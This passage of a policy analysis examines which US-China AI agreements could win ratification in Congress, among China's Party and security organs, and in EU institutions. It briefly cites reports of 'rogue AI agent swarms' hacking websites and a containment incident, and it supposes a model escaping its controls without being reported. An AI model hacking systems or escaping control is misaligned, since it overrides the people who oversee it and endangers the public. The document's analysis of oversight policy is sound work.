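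Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act. Its original version would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The plan to override state laws alienated some safety advocates and Democrats. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed requiring a "kill switch" in powerful models and authorizing the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns.

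These bills could help an international agreement even though they are not about one. A president who can compel companies to submit models for testing can promise China that the testing will happen. But sponsoring one of these bills does not amount to endorsing a deal. Hawley, for example, supports federal tests but may not be willing to let Beijing see the results.

### China hawks and opponents of restrictive rules

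Members of Congress who are hawkish on China want the United States to use technology policy to stay ahead of a military rival. *The Big Picture*, a review of congressional politics by the consultancy The Asia Group, counts 188 China bills from Republicans and 46 from Democrats in the first half of 2025. It names Tom Cotton, Pete Ricketts and Mike Rounds among the leading Senate hawks. All three argued for tighter controls on advanced technology and criticised Trump's decision to allow sales of advanced chips to China.

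Hawkishness toward China crosses party lines. Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, Ricketts and the Democrat Chris Coons led a group of 16 senators from both parties behind a resolution urging a tough stance. NOTUS's *Bipartisan Senators Push Tough China Stance Before Trump-Xi Summit* quotes Coons warning against big concessions in exchange for "fig leaves". The resolution dealt with the relationship as a whole, so it does not show how the 16 would vote on AI. When the administration announced AI talks after the summit, Semafor found that some supporters of a dialogue channel distrusted China, while sceptics thought that talks could backfire.

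House Speaker Mike Johnson opposes restrictive rules for other reasons. He said in September that the industry's warnings about human extinction were overstated and that companies could slow down voluntarily. With a moratorium, he said, "we will lose our edge to China". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found other Republicans less dismissive but still hesitant. Thom Tillis rejected Trump's description of the danger as a hoax but wanted industry to design the rules first. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote on any solution in the short time available.

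Johnson's point about China is an argument against the United States stopping alone. It would not apply if China also paused and American officials could verify it. This does not make him a supporter, because he also thinks the danger is exaggerated and the companies can police themselves. A hawk who expects China to cheat has a different objection, which better verification might answer, though that might require letting Chinese inspectors into American laboratories.

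### What the September warnings changed

Congress was already discussing AI incidents before several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly in September that their companies' products could threaten human existence. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a House Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

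Within a week, members of Congress were reviving old bills and starting new groups. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were demanding a vote. They wrote in a letter that "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public websites had removed any doubt about the harm such agents could do. Lieu privately proposed a bipartisan committee on AI to Democratic leaders. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the autumn recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards.

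Most of the visible movement was among members who already favoured rules. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, and Johnson signalled that the House would not act before its recess, which lasted until after the election. By the end of the month, bipartisan talks on a Senate bill had stopped. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

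Congress had enacted no restrictions on AI development by 4 December, but the proposals had become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

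Between September and December, the bills became stronger but did not attract a broader coalition. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act does not have Obernolte's name on it, though she says the two are still talking.

### Public opinion on regulation, a slowdown and China

A Reuters poll published in October 2026 found that most American voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and that most wanted new regulations. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), the later report that cites the poll, gives no percentages, question wording or sample size, so it supports only the general point. A poll published by the newsletter Transformer in December went further. According to Hashim and colleagues' summary, it found that voters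 wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. "Slowdown" could mean a decision by the United States alone or an agreement with other countries, and voters might answer differently about each.

Neither result measures support for a treaty with China. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment does not either, because it did not ask Americans about a bilateral deal with China.

Americans' views of China are mostly negative, though less intensely than before. The Asia Group cites polls in which 77 percent of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of China in 2025. The share with a very unfavourable opinion fell from 43 to 33 percent in a year, and the share who considered China the greatest threat to the United States fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 42 percent in 2025. Someone who distrusts China may reject any agreement with it, or may want one with strict inspections. Researchers could tell these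 two groups apart by surveying people about the same agreement with strict and with weak verification.

The votes on data centres in November 2026 are even less direct evidence. Voters sided against data centres in nearly every local measure, and CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A resident who objects to a data centre nearby may be happy for it to be built in another state, or for the United States to build more data centres than China does. The measures were also held in places where the issue was already contentious, so they are not a representative sample of the country.

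They may still affect AI policy by showing politicians that opposing the industry can be popular. Schumer responded by making protection from higher energy costs a priority for 2027. A law on electricity prices would meet that demand without advancing an agreement with China.

### What changes in January 2027

The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. Lee (2026) reports in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* that Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats by 4 December, with two races undecided. The Democratic caucus in the Senate will grow from 47 to 56 members, including two independents.

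If every Democrat votes yes, this cuts the number of Republican votes needed to approve a treaty from 20 to 11, and the number needed to end debate on a congressional-executive agreement from 13 to four. Democrats will also chair the committees, so no Republican chairman will be able to hold up a treaty as Helms did.

But the 11 would have to come from a smaller group that is probably harder to persuade. Susan Collins of Maine, one of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START, lost her seat, and Tillis is retiring. Cotton, Ricketts and Rounds all won re-election.

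Democrats will find it much harder to impose rules that Trump opposes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so they would need at least 28 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans if everyone votes. Ed Mills, an analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, suggested that Democrats could put AI rules into bills that must pass every year. The annual defence bill is one such bill, and it already attracts provisions on China. Mills also thought that a crisis could create enough support to overcome the president's opposition. In terms of the inspection example, such a crisis would lower the value of having no agreement.

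The veto matters less for an international agreement, because the president would normally ask Congress to approve it. A Democratic Congress can therefore make it easier for Trump to ratify a deal he wants, but it cannot make him negotiate one. Its members could hold hearings, call AI executives to testify and write more letters. They might also refuse to support a deal because they don't want to reward a president they distrust. After the Beijing summit, Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, including Van Hollen, signed a statement saying that dialogue with China was important but that Trump had failed to use the meeting to advance American objectives.

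### Which agreements could win approval

The American win-set includes dialogue, an incident channel, exchanges of testing methods and rules about human control of weapons, as long as they remain political commitments. Trump has already agreed to several of these without a vote, and many Democrats want him to do more. The companies and the security agencies still have to cooperate, and Congress could cut off funding, but no majority in either house has tried to stop the talks.

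A promise by both countries to make testing compulsory is a borderline case. From January it could pass as a congressional-executive agreement with the votes of the Democrats and four Republican senators. Hawley could plausibly be one of the four, because he already wants federal testing. The president would also have to sign it, and he has repeatedly rejected compulsory rules. If he changed his mind, he could probably bring some Republicans with him, so his position matters more here than the current count of senators.

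For now, the win-set appears to exclude a treaty that would let foreign inspectors into American laboratories, impose a mutual pause, or ban superintelligence. Van Hollen and his colleagues asked Trump only to consider a pause, and no Republican senator signed their letter. This judgement rests on public positions, which politicians may exaggerate and which a serious incident could change quickly.

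An agreement that gave China advanced chips in exchange for its cooperation would face opponents in both parties, whatever its safety provisions. Trump could try to avoid a vote by using his existing authority over exports, but at hearings in early December, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive over chips diverted to China.

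## China: Party, security organs and companies

China has no independent legislature that could refuse an agreement its leaders want, but an agreement still needs ratification in Putnam's wide sense. The top leaders of the Communist Party must accept the terms, and then ministries, security organs, provinces and companies must carry them out.

### The Standing Committee's vote

Formally, China's 1990 law on concluding treaties leaves ratification to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 legislators that usually meets every two months. The committee decides on political treaties, agreements about territory or extradition, agreements that conflict with Chinese law, and any others whose parties agree to require ratification. Lesser agreements may need only the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, and some only have to be filed.

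A treaty admitting foreign inspectors to Chinese laboratories would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee, since it would probably conflict with Chinese laws on data and state secrets, but an arrangement to exchange notices of AI incidents might not need to go there. A Chinese ministry can conclude an agreement on matters within its own powers, but it must go to the State Council when the subject involves another ministry's powers, as most questions about AI do. Negotiators must also return to the State Council before accepting major changes to a draft it has approved.

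The Party decides on major treaties before the legislature does. Regulations in force since January 2023 require officials to report treaties that involve vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before China concludes them, according to People's Daily Online's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). The Central Committee has about 200 full members and normally meets once a year, so Xi and the few leaders around him presumably decide. Those leaders include Zhao Leji, who chairs the legislature's Standing Committee.

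The Standing Committee can act quickly when the leaders want a treaty. On 30 May 2025 China signed a convention in Hong Kong to create the International Organization for Mediation, a Chinese initiative. The Standing Committee ratified it the following month, on the condition that China would not submit its World Trade Organization disputes to the new body (IOMed, 2025). But China did not ratify a convention on crimes against civil aviation until October 2022, after signing it in September 2010 (China Justice Observer, *China Ratifies Convention on the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*, 2022). It has still not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which it signed in 1996, although no Chinese legislator could hold the treaty up as Senator Jesse Helms did in the United States. The leaders rarely explain such delays, but their own priorities are a more plausible cause than opposition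 among legislators.

### Who answers to whom

Xi heads the Party, the armed forces and several of the Party commissions that coordinate ministries. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) identifies the senior officials who divide responsibility for AI below him. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has influence over the Cyberspace Administration and the security apparatus. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier, oversees science, technology and economic planning. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing handles industry, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng handles finance and trade with the United States. The military reports through its own commission. Asia Society attributes this division to Xi's practice of balancing portfolios among his senior officials, which keeps any one of them from having sole charge of AI.

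He Lifeng has conducted the recent AI talks, including on 20 September 2026, when he led the Chinese team that met Bessent in New York for trade talks that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The commerce ministry said it would handle the follow-up through the same trade consultations, Global Times reported. At the 2024 Geneva talks, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The change gives China a more senior negotiator and makes it easier to exchange concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs or chips. But the cyberspace regulator, the intelligence service and the army do not answer to He. Asia Society warns that the formal negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most.

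The roles in the table below are documented, mostly by Asia Society. The government seldom reveals disagreements between ministries, so each body's aims and means of obstruction are inferred from its mandate.

| Body | Documented role | Likely aim (inferred) | What it could withhold or block (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Led the 2024 talks; promotes China's global AI proposals | Diplomatic recognition and a role for the UN | Agreement on wording |
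| Commerce ministry | Speaks for the trade talks that now include AI; runs export controls | Relief from American controls | Progress on AI during a trade dispute |
| Cyberspace Administration | Registers AI services and requires security assessments | Control over what models tell Chinese users | Its assessments of Chinese models |
| Industry ministry | Industrial policy and technical standards | Growth of Chinese chip and AI firms | Information about chip production |
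| Planning commission | Data centres, investment and chip supply | Self-sufficiency in computing | Records of data centres and their capacity |
| Science ministry | Research funding; has represented China at AI summits | Continued research and foreign contacts | Limits on state-funded research |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and state security | Protection of secrets from foreign inspectors | Access to sites; intelligence about incidents |
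| Public security ministry | Cybercrime and the security of company networks | Help against criminals who use AI | Incident reports from companies |
| Military | Tracks commercial AI for military use | Freedom to develop and use military AI | Changes to operating procedures |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Links research institutes that work on AI safety | Recognition as a counterpart for foreign experts | Technical advice, but no permission |

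Some of these bodies have obstructed agreements or contacts before. In July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said that Washington would let it resume sales of its H20 chip to China, the Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry refused a telephone call from the US defense secretary. The top leaders may have approved both actions, so neither proves that an agency defied Xi. But both show that an agreement could fail in practice because customers never receive approved chips or nobody answers a crisis line.

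CnAISDA brought together existing institutes in February 2025, with support from the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the governance scholar Xue Lan. It does not test models itself, although several of its members do. Its closest American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a government office that tests models from the leading companies. Asia Society argues that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who can evaluate advanced models are not the officials who hold power. If American testers shared a method with CnAISDA, the Cyberspace Administration could decline to use it.

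### Fear of AI, diplomatic standing and chips

Chinese officials have become more worried about AI since the spring of 2026, when Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Lizzi Lee, a specialist on the Chinese economy, wrote in the DigiChina forum that officials first treated the model's abilities as American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. By her account, they later worried that American companies would keep such tools for themselves while Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems remained exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a real incentive to agree on rules about misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication.

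The concern also appears in version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, technical guidance that China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025. The framework covers loss of control over AI and misuse in cyberattacks or in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it introduces a system for grading risks. American and Chinese experts could use it as a starting point for shared definitions, though it does not commit China to any limit on its models.

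At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. In September 2026 he told Trump that their countries could jointly prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese account reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that when Xi repeated his call for human control in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Xi's appeals are weak evidence of what China would accept, because a leader who expects the other side to refuse can call for cooperation without having to say which Chinese laboratories inspectors could enter.

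An agreement would also improve China's diplomatic standing. The Chinese government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Xi promoted the organisation at the APEC summit that November. Asia Times reported that China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. If the organisation has a founding treaty, the Standing Committee could ratify it as quickly as it did the mediation convention.

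Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington sought the September talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after the 28 partnerships. But Trump and Xi had agreed to start talks in May, before the partnerships. The partnerships may even reduce China's need for a bilateral deal, because they give its diplomats another way to influence AI rules. Still, bilateral talks give China equal standing with the United States, which a conference of smaller countries cannot provide. A Chinese official statement in September called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

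Chinese leaders disagree about the value of relief from American export controls, which looks like the obvious side payment. Lee distinguishes "development boosters", who want the computing power, from "security hawks", who fear dependence on American technology. By May 2026 the US government had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), but Nvidia had delivered none. In November Bessent was still describing a "paucity of orders", AsiaOne reported, and the US government had just tightened controls again.

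Offering China more H200s would be a poorly targeted side payment. It would please Alibaba and Tencent, which already have reasons to want good relations with the United States, but do little for a security official who regards the chips as the problem. Easier access to the machines that make advanced chips might appeal to both the companies and security officials because it would help China produce its own chips, but that would also make it much harder for an American president to offer.

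### Self-reliance, secrecy and growth

The Fudan researchers thought that China was willing to discuss AI safety but unlikely to build critical computing systems on foreign supplies it considered insecure. Chinese AI chips made up more than 41 percent of domestic shipments in 2025. As that share rises, an American promise to relax chip controls will win fewer concessions from China.

American rules also require chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing, and the Fudan researchers report Chinese worries that someone could tamper with the chips or install a backdoor there. Chinese officials who distrust these tests are unlikely to welcome a permanent monitoring device like the one Aarne and Petrie discuss, unless Chinese engineers can examine its design and help control its manufacture.

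Each government could favour inspections in principle and still treat the other's inspectors as spies. Chinese researchers have argued that testers need access to a model to judge its safety. Asia Society says Americans can easily read this argument as an attempt to obtain American technology. Chinese officials have reason to be suspicious too, because American laboratories now work closely with security agencies.

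Growth targets have the same effect. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told a World Economic Forum panel in June 2026 that the country's main advantage was its many factories and other uses for AI, and had never been building the largest model. That view leaves some room for agreement, because a limit on the most powerful models would hurt China less if most of the gains come from using ordinary ones. But a rule that slowed deployment would directly threaten the targets.

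Chinese companies might resist one of Washington's main aims. In May Bessent said that the two governments would try to stop "non-state actors" from obtaining advanced models. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a model on their own computers, and developers abroad have widely adopted these models. Once a company has published the weights, it cannot keep the model from criminals. A rule against releasing dangerous models would therefore restrict a successful business strategy and might weaken China's appeal to its new partners. Companies would probably accept a duty to remove specific dangerous abilities more readily than a ban on open release.

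Expert and public opinion gives only a rough idea of the limits. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, predicted before the September summit that the talks would produce a few toothless clauses because the United States would not compromise on technology access. Such commentary shows which criticisms editors will print, but censorship hides many others. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey is better evidence of ordinary people's views, though not of how they would react to a specific agreement. Nationalist protest could make a visible concession to the United States politically harder.

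On this evidence, China's win-set probably includes an incident channel, shared tests for hacking or biological risks, and general rules about human control of weapons. These give Chinese leaders some protection and a diplomatic success while exposing few secrets. Routine American inspections of laboratories and a long halt to advanced AI are probably outside the win-set. A limited halt that applied equally to American companies is harder to judge. China might gain from it because it is behind, but security officials would have to accept some way of checking compliance.

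### Whether Xi can deliver what he signs

No court or legislature can overrule Xi, and central authorities can stop even a very large company, but this does not guarantee that he can deliver whatever he signs. In November 2020 the authorities halted the stock market debut of the financial technology firm Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, although regulators had already approved it. An American president who had to sue a company or ask Congress for new powers could not act so fast.

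But an order to stop one famous company is easy to check, whereas most promises about AI would require thousands of people to report accurately on themselves. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a national system for hospitals to report infectious diseases directly to the central authorities. When a new pneumonia appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019, local health officials kept early cases out of that system. Someone at an AI company who discovers that a model has escaped its controls might have similar reasons to keep quiet, and so might the city officials who have promoted the company. Xi could sincerely promise to notify the United States of such incidents and then fail to do so because nobody had told him about one.

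His ability to deliver therefore depends on what he has promised. The rule that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons concerns a small number of officers and systems under his direct command. A rule for all military uses of AI would involve many more units and suppliers. It would also have to cover the army's small teams in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen, which work with ordinary companies to find commercial technology the army could use.

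### How a strict treaty could fail in China

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a much more demanding agreement. It would prohibit developing superintelligence for 20 years, ban AI systems that improve other AI systems, and require licences for models above certain sizes. National regulators with "adequate independence" from politics would enforce the rules and could stop training and dissolve companies.

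No Chinese regulator has that independence. If the leaders decided that a national project mattered more than the treaty, the regulator would have to give way. The plan could still work if the regulator were competent and outsiders could check its findings. China's civil nuclear industry provides some support for this, because Party-led agencies supervise it and the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects some of its sites. But the precedent is limited because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civilian sites to offer for inspection. A ban on superintelligence would achieve little if China could leave its most advanced laboratories off the list.

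Provinces could undermine enforcement too. They cannot conclude treaties, but their officials carry out much of national policy, and they compete for investment and growth. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. Enforcement improved after the central government sent its own inspectors. A province might similarly protect an AI company it regards as its champion, such as iFlytek in Anhui. But the largest AI training runs need large data centres, which central inspectors could find more easily than thousands of small polluters.

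Companies might also evade a licensing requirement based on the amount of computing used in training. They could use unregistered chips, split a project into parts that each fall below the limit, or give a smaller model more computing power when it answers questions. Weak internal oversight at some Chinese firms makes this more likely, but American companies could use the same methods. This is mainly an argument against relying on a single threshold, and it doesn't depend on China's political system.

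The most serious danger is that China's leaders themselves change their minds about the treaty. While China depends on foreign technology, the threat of losing it gives them a reason to comply. Once Chinese factories can make enough advanced chips, that threat weakens, and the government might decide that building superintelligence first is worth breaking the treaty. The slow H200 orders suggest that access to American chips is already becoming a weaker incentive. The United States could decide the same, and it has less reason to fear losing Chinese technology.

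These arguments rest on analogies with pollution, finance and nuclear power, so they describe ways a treaty could fail but not how likely each one is. They also make a treaty harder to draft, because party committees inside companies could help the central government enforce it against a reluctant province or firm, but could just as easily help hide a programme that the leaders had secretly approved. Only outside verification could guard against that, and the more intrusive it is, the more likely the security organs are to oppose the treaty before China ratifies it.

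## The European Union: who negotiates and who must consent

The European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiates AI agreements with foreign governments. It needs approval from the Council, where ministers of the 27 member states vote, and usually from the European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect directly. Each minister in the Council also answers to a government and a parliament at home.

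This adds a level to Putnam's two. The member states are ratifiers for the Commission, but their governments also negotiate with one another in Brussels and with their own coalitions and voters. Some agreements also need separate approval in every member state, and it is often unclear in advance whether an AI agreement would be one of them.

### Article 218, step by step

Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU sets out how the EU negotiates international agreements (European Union, 2020). The Commission recommends opening talks, and the Council authorises them. If the agreement mainly concerns foreign and security policy, the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs makes the recommendation instead. The Council can attach directives to the negotiating mandate and appoint a committee that the negotiator must consult. Parliament has a right to be informed throughout the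 negotiations but does not vote on the mandate.

Once negotiators agree on a text, the Council decides whether to authorise signature, and it can apply the agreement provisionally before ratification. The Council then needs Parliament's consent for any agreement in a field where the two normally legislate together, which includes most regulation of commercial AI. In some other fields the Council only has to ask for Parliament's opinion, and it doesn't have to consult Parliament at all if the agreement is purely about foreign and security policy. Finally, the Council concludes the agreement, which then binds the EU institutions and every member state.

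Parliament can consent or refuse but cannot amend the text, so its vote fits Putnam's model closely. Parliament gained most of this power only when the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009. *Navigating Art. 218 TFEU* explains that before then, the Council needed Parliament's assent in far fewer cases.

The Council normally decides by qualified majority. To sign and conclude an agreement, it needs the support of at least 15 governments representing 65 percent of the EU's population, so one government cannot usually stop a deal on commercial AI. Some fields, including foreign policy and taxation, require unanimity. Any member state or any of the three institutions can also ask the Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court finds it incompatible, the agreement cannot take effect unless the parties amend it or the member states change the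 treaties.

Political commitments such as the Bletchley Declaration avoid most of these steps, but the Commission still needs the Council's approval to sign them. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the Commission should have obtained that approval before signing a non-binding text with Switzerland.

### How the AI Act enlarged the EU's powers

The EU can act only where its members have given it power, or "competence". Where competence is exclusive, as in trade, only the EU can make laws and treaties. Where it is shared, as in most of the single market, member states can act until the EU does.

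A rule in the European Union's *Part One Principles* can turn shared competence into exclusive competence when an international agreement "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The Court developed this rule in a 1971 case about road transport. If EU law already sets how AI companies must document their models, France cannot promise Japan that companies in France will follow different rules.

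The AI Act of 2024 set common rules for the sale and use of AI across the EU, and it mostly prevents member states from adding their own. Governments that voted for this internal-market law therefore also gave up much of their freedom to make treaties about AI.

Member states kept control of national security, which the Treaty on European Union describes as the "sole responsibility" of each member state. The AI Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore covers a model used by a French bank but not a version used only by French intelligence. Member states cooperate on defence, but major decisions require unanimity, which is hard to reach among countries that include nuclear-armed France and neutral states such as Austria and Ireland.

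### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries. It includes all 27 EU members but is separate from the EU. In 2022 it began negotiating a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with the United States, Canada and Japan taking part as observers.

EU governments first had to settle what the Commission could negotiate. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) set out two options. Option A included statements that national security was the member states' responsibility and that the talks fell partly within their competence. Option B omitted both statements and required the Commission to keep national security out of the convention, in line with the proposed AI Act.

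The final mandate, *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (Council of the European Union, 2022), contained both of Option A's statements. It authorised the Commission to negotiate only on matters within the EU's exclusive competence and let member states decide later whether to join the convention themselves. The AI Act was still a proposal, so the mandate had to rely partly on "foreseeable future" EU rules.

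The hardest dispute abroad was over whether the convention should cover private companies. The EU wanted it to cover them unless a country opted out, while the United States wanted it to cover them only if a country opted in. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, by the law firm Akin Gump, reported that the Americans and their allies threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. European governments wanted the United States to join because most of the leading AI companies are American, the National Law Review noted, but they feared that exempting those companies would weaken the treaty.

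The March 2024 compromise applies the convention's obligations to public authorities and to companies working for them. Each party chooses whether to apply the same obligations to all other companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly regretted this difference, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty* reported that the EU's data protection supervisor had called the weakened draft a "missed opportunity".

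The EU chose to apply the obligations to companies, which required little extra of it because the AI Act would regulate those companies anyway. A study by the think tank GPPi found that the Commission and the United States dominated the talks. Their domestic positions explain the result on companies well, since the Commission was asking for rules that the EU was already adopting, while American negotiators would have had to impose new ones.

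The convention also excludes national security and defence. The exclusion protected the member states' security agencies, but it strengthened the Commission's claim to act alone by removing the subject on which the member states' competence was clearest.

The Commission argued in its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) that the convention and the AI Act had the same scope, including the same exclusions.

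Portugal disagreed, arguing in a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024) that the exclusion was not total because the convention still requires security agencies to respect international law and democratic institutions. It concluded that the subject was partly a shared competence. The Council nevertheless authorised signature on 28 August 2024, with 24 governments in favour and three abstaining.

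| Step | Who decided | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Council | 21 November 2022 |
| Final text | Council of Europe's AI committee | March 2024 |
| Signature | Commission, with the Council's authorisation | 5 September 2024 |
| Consent | Parliament, by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions | 11 March 2026 |
| Conclusion | Council | 21 April 2026 |
| Ratification | EU | 15 May 2026 |

*Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026) resolved the question of competence in the EU's favour. It cited the overlap with the AI Act and other EU laws, and declared that only the EU should become a party. The member states then worried mainly about votes. The EU wants 27 votes, one for each member, in the conference of the parties, which will interpret the convention and consider amendments. The conference must adopt its voting rules by consensus, so any other party could object.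 If the EU fails to get the 27 votes, the Commission is supposed to propose that member states join as well. France had warned in 2024 that it would hold the Commission to this.

The convention is not yet in force. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* explains that it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, but only one ratification, by the EU. No other is known as of early December 2026. The EU's decision to join alone has made the threshold harder to reach. None of its 27 members signed separately, so the three member-state ratifications must come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

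### Two agreements that Parliament refused

Parliament approved the AI convention by a wide margin, but it has rejected agreements that the Council had already signed. The first important case concerned SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury searched copies of these messages held in the United States for signs of terrorist financing. SWIFT then began storing its European messages in Europe, so the Treasury needed an agreement with the EU to keep its access.

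The EU signed an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before Parliament gained its new powers. Many MEPs resented the timing and thought the agreement gave too little protection to Europeans' data. On 11 February 2010, Parliament rejected it by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions, despite direct appeals from senior American officials.

The two sides had a new text by June. It required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request before SWIFT sent any data. It also let the EU place an official in Washington to monitor searches, and it gave Europeans clearer rights to have their data corrected. The Treasury could still receive data in bulk and keep it for up to five years. Parliament approved this version on 8 July 2010 by 484 votes to 109, with 12 abstentions.

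Parliament could not later withdraw its consent. In October 2013, after press reports that American intelligence had tapped SWIFT's data outside the agreement, Parliament voted 280 to 254 to ask for a suspension. Under Article 218, only the Council can suspend an agreement, on a proposal from the Commission or the High Representative. The Commission did not propose a suspension, and the agreement stayed in force.

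The second case was the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), which the EU had negotiated with the United States, Japan and eight other countries. The EU and 22 of its then 27 members signed it in January 2012. Opponents feared that its copyright provisions would encourage surveillance and censorship of the internet, and large protests followed in many European cities. Several governments, including Germany's, delayed their approval. The Commission asked the Court of Justice to examine the agreement, but Parliament rejected it on 4 July 2012 without waiting for the Court's opinion. The vote was 478 to 39, with 165 abstentions.

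Nobody renegotiated ACTA, which had eleven parties, a finished text, and many opponents who wanted no agreement at all. In the SWIFT case, the United States urgently needed the bank data and could meet some of Parliament's objections by adding safeguards. An AI agreement that let foreign testers see Europeans' personal data might meet objections like those to the SWIFT deal, which negotiators could answer with safeguards. An agreement that seemed to threaten ordinary people's use of AI could provoke a broader campaign, as ACTA did.

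### France, Germany and the rules for frontier models

Member states have disagreed about frontier models since before the AI Act passed. In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the general-purpose models that many other AI products depend on. They proposed codes of conduct that companies would write themselves, with no penalties at first, and argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Parliament wanted binding rules, and Spain, which was chairing the Council, looked for a compromise.

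France, Germany and Italy have about 47 percent of the EU's population. Four governments representing more than 35 percent can block a qualified majority, so the three needed only one more to stop the AI Act. Companies such as France's Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules. But Germany accepted the compromise in January 2024, France held out a few days longer, and on 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text.

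The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties are binding, but a code of practice helps companies show that they comply, which preserves part of what the three governments wanted.

Later disagreements have mostly been about other parts of the Act. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June 2025, and in November 2025 France and Germany together sought a 12-month delay to the rules on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment. American officials were pressing for softer rules at the same time.

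The compromise gives the Commission a firm position on anything the Act already settles. An agreement that required foreign companies to test their models and report incidents would add little to what European companies must already do. A weaker agreement would also be acceptable if it let the EU keep stricter rules, as the Framework Convention does. But a treaty that forced the EU to relax the Act would need new legislation, which Parliament could refuse to pass.

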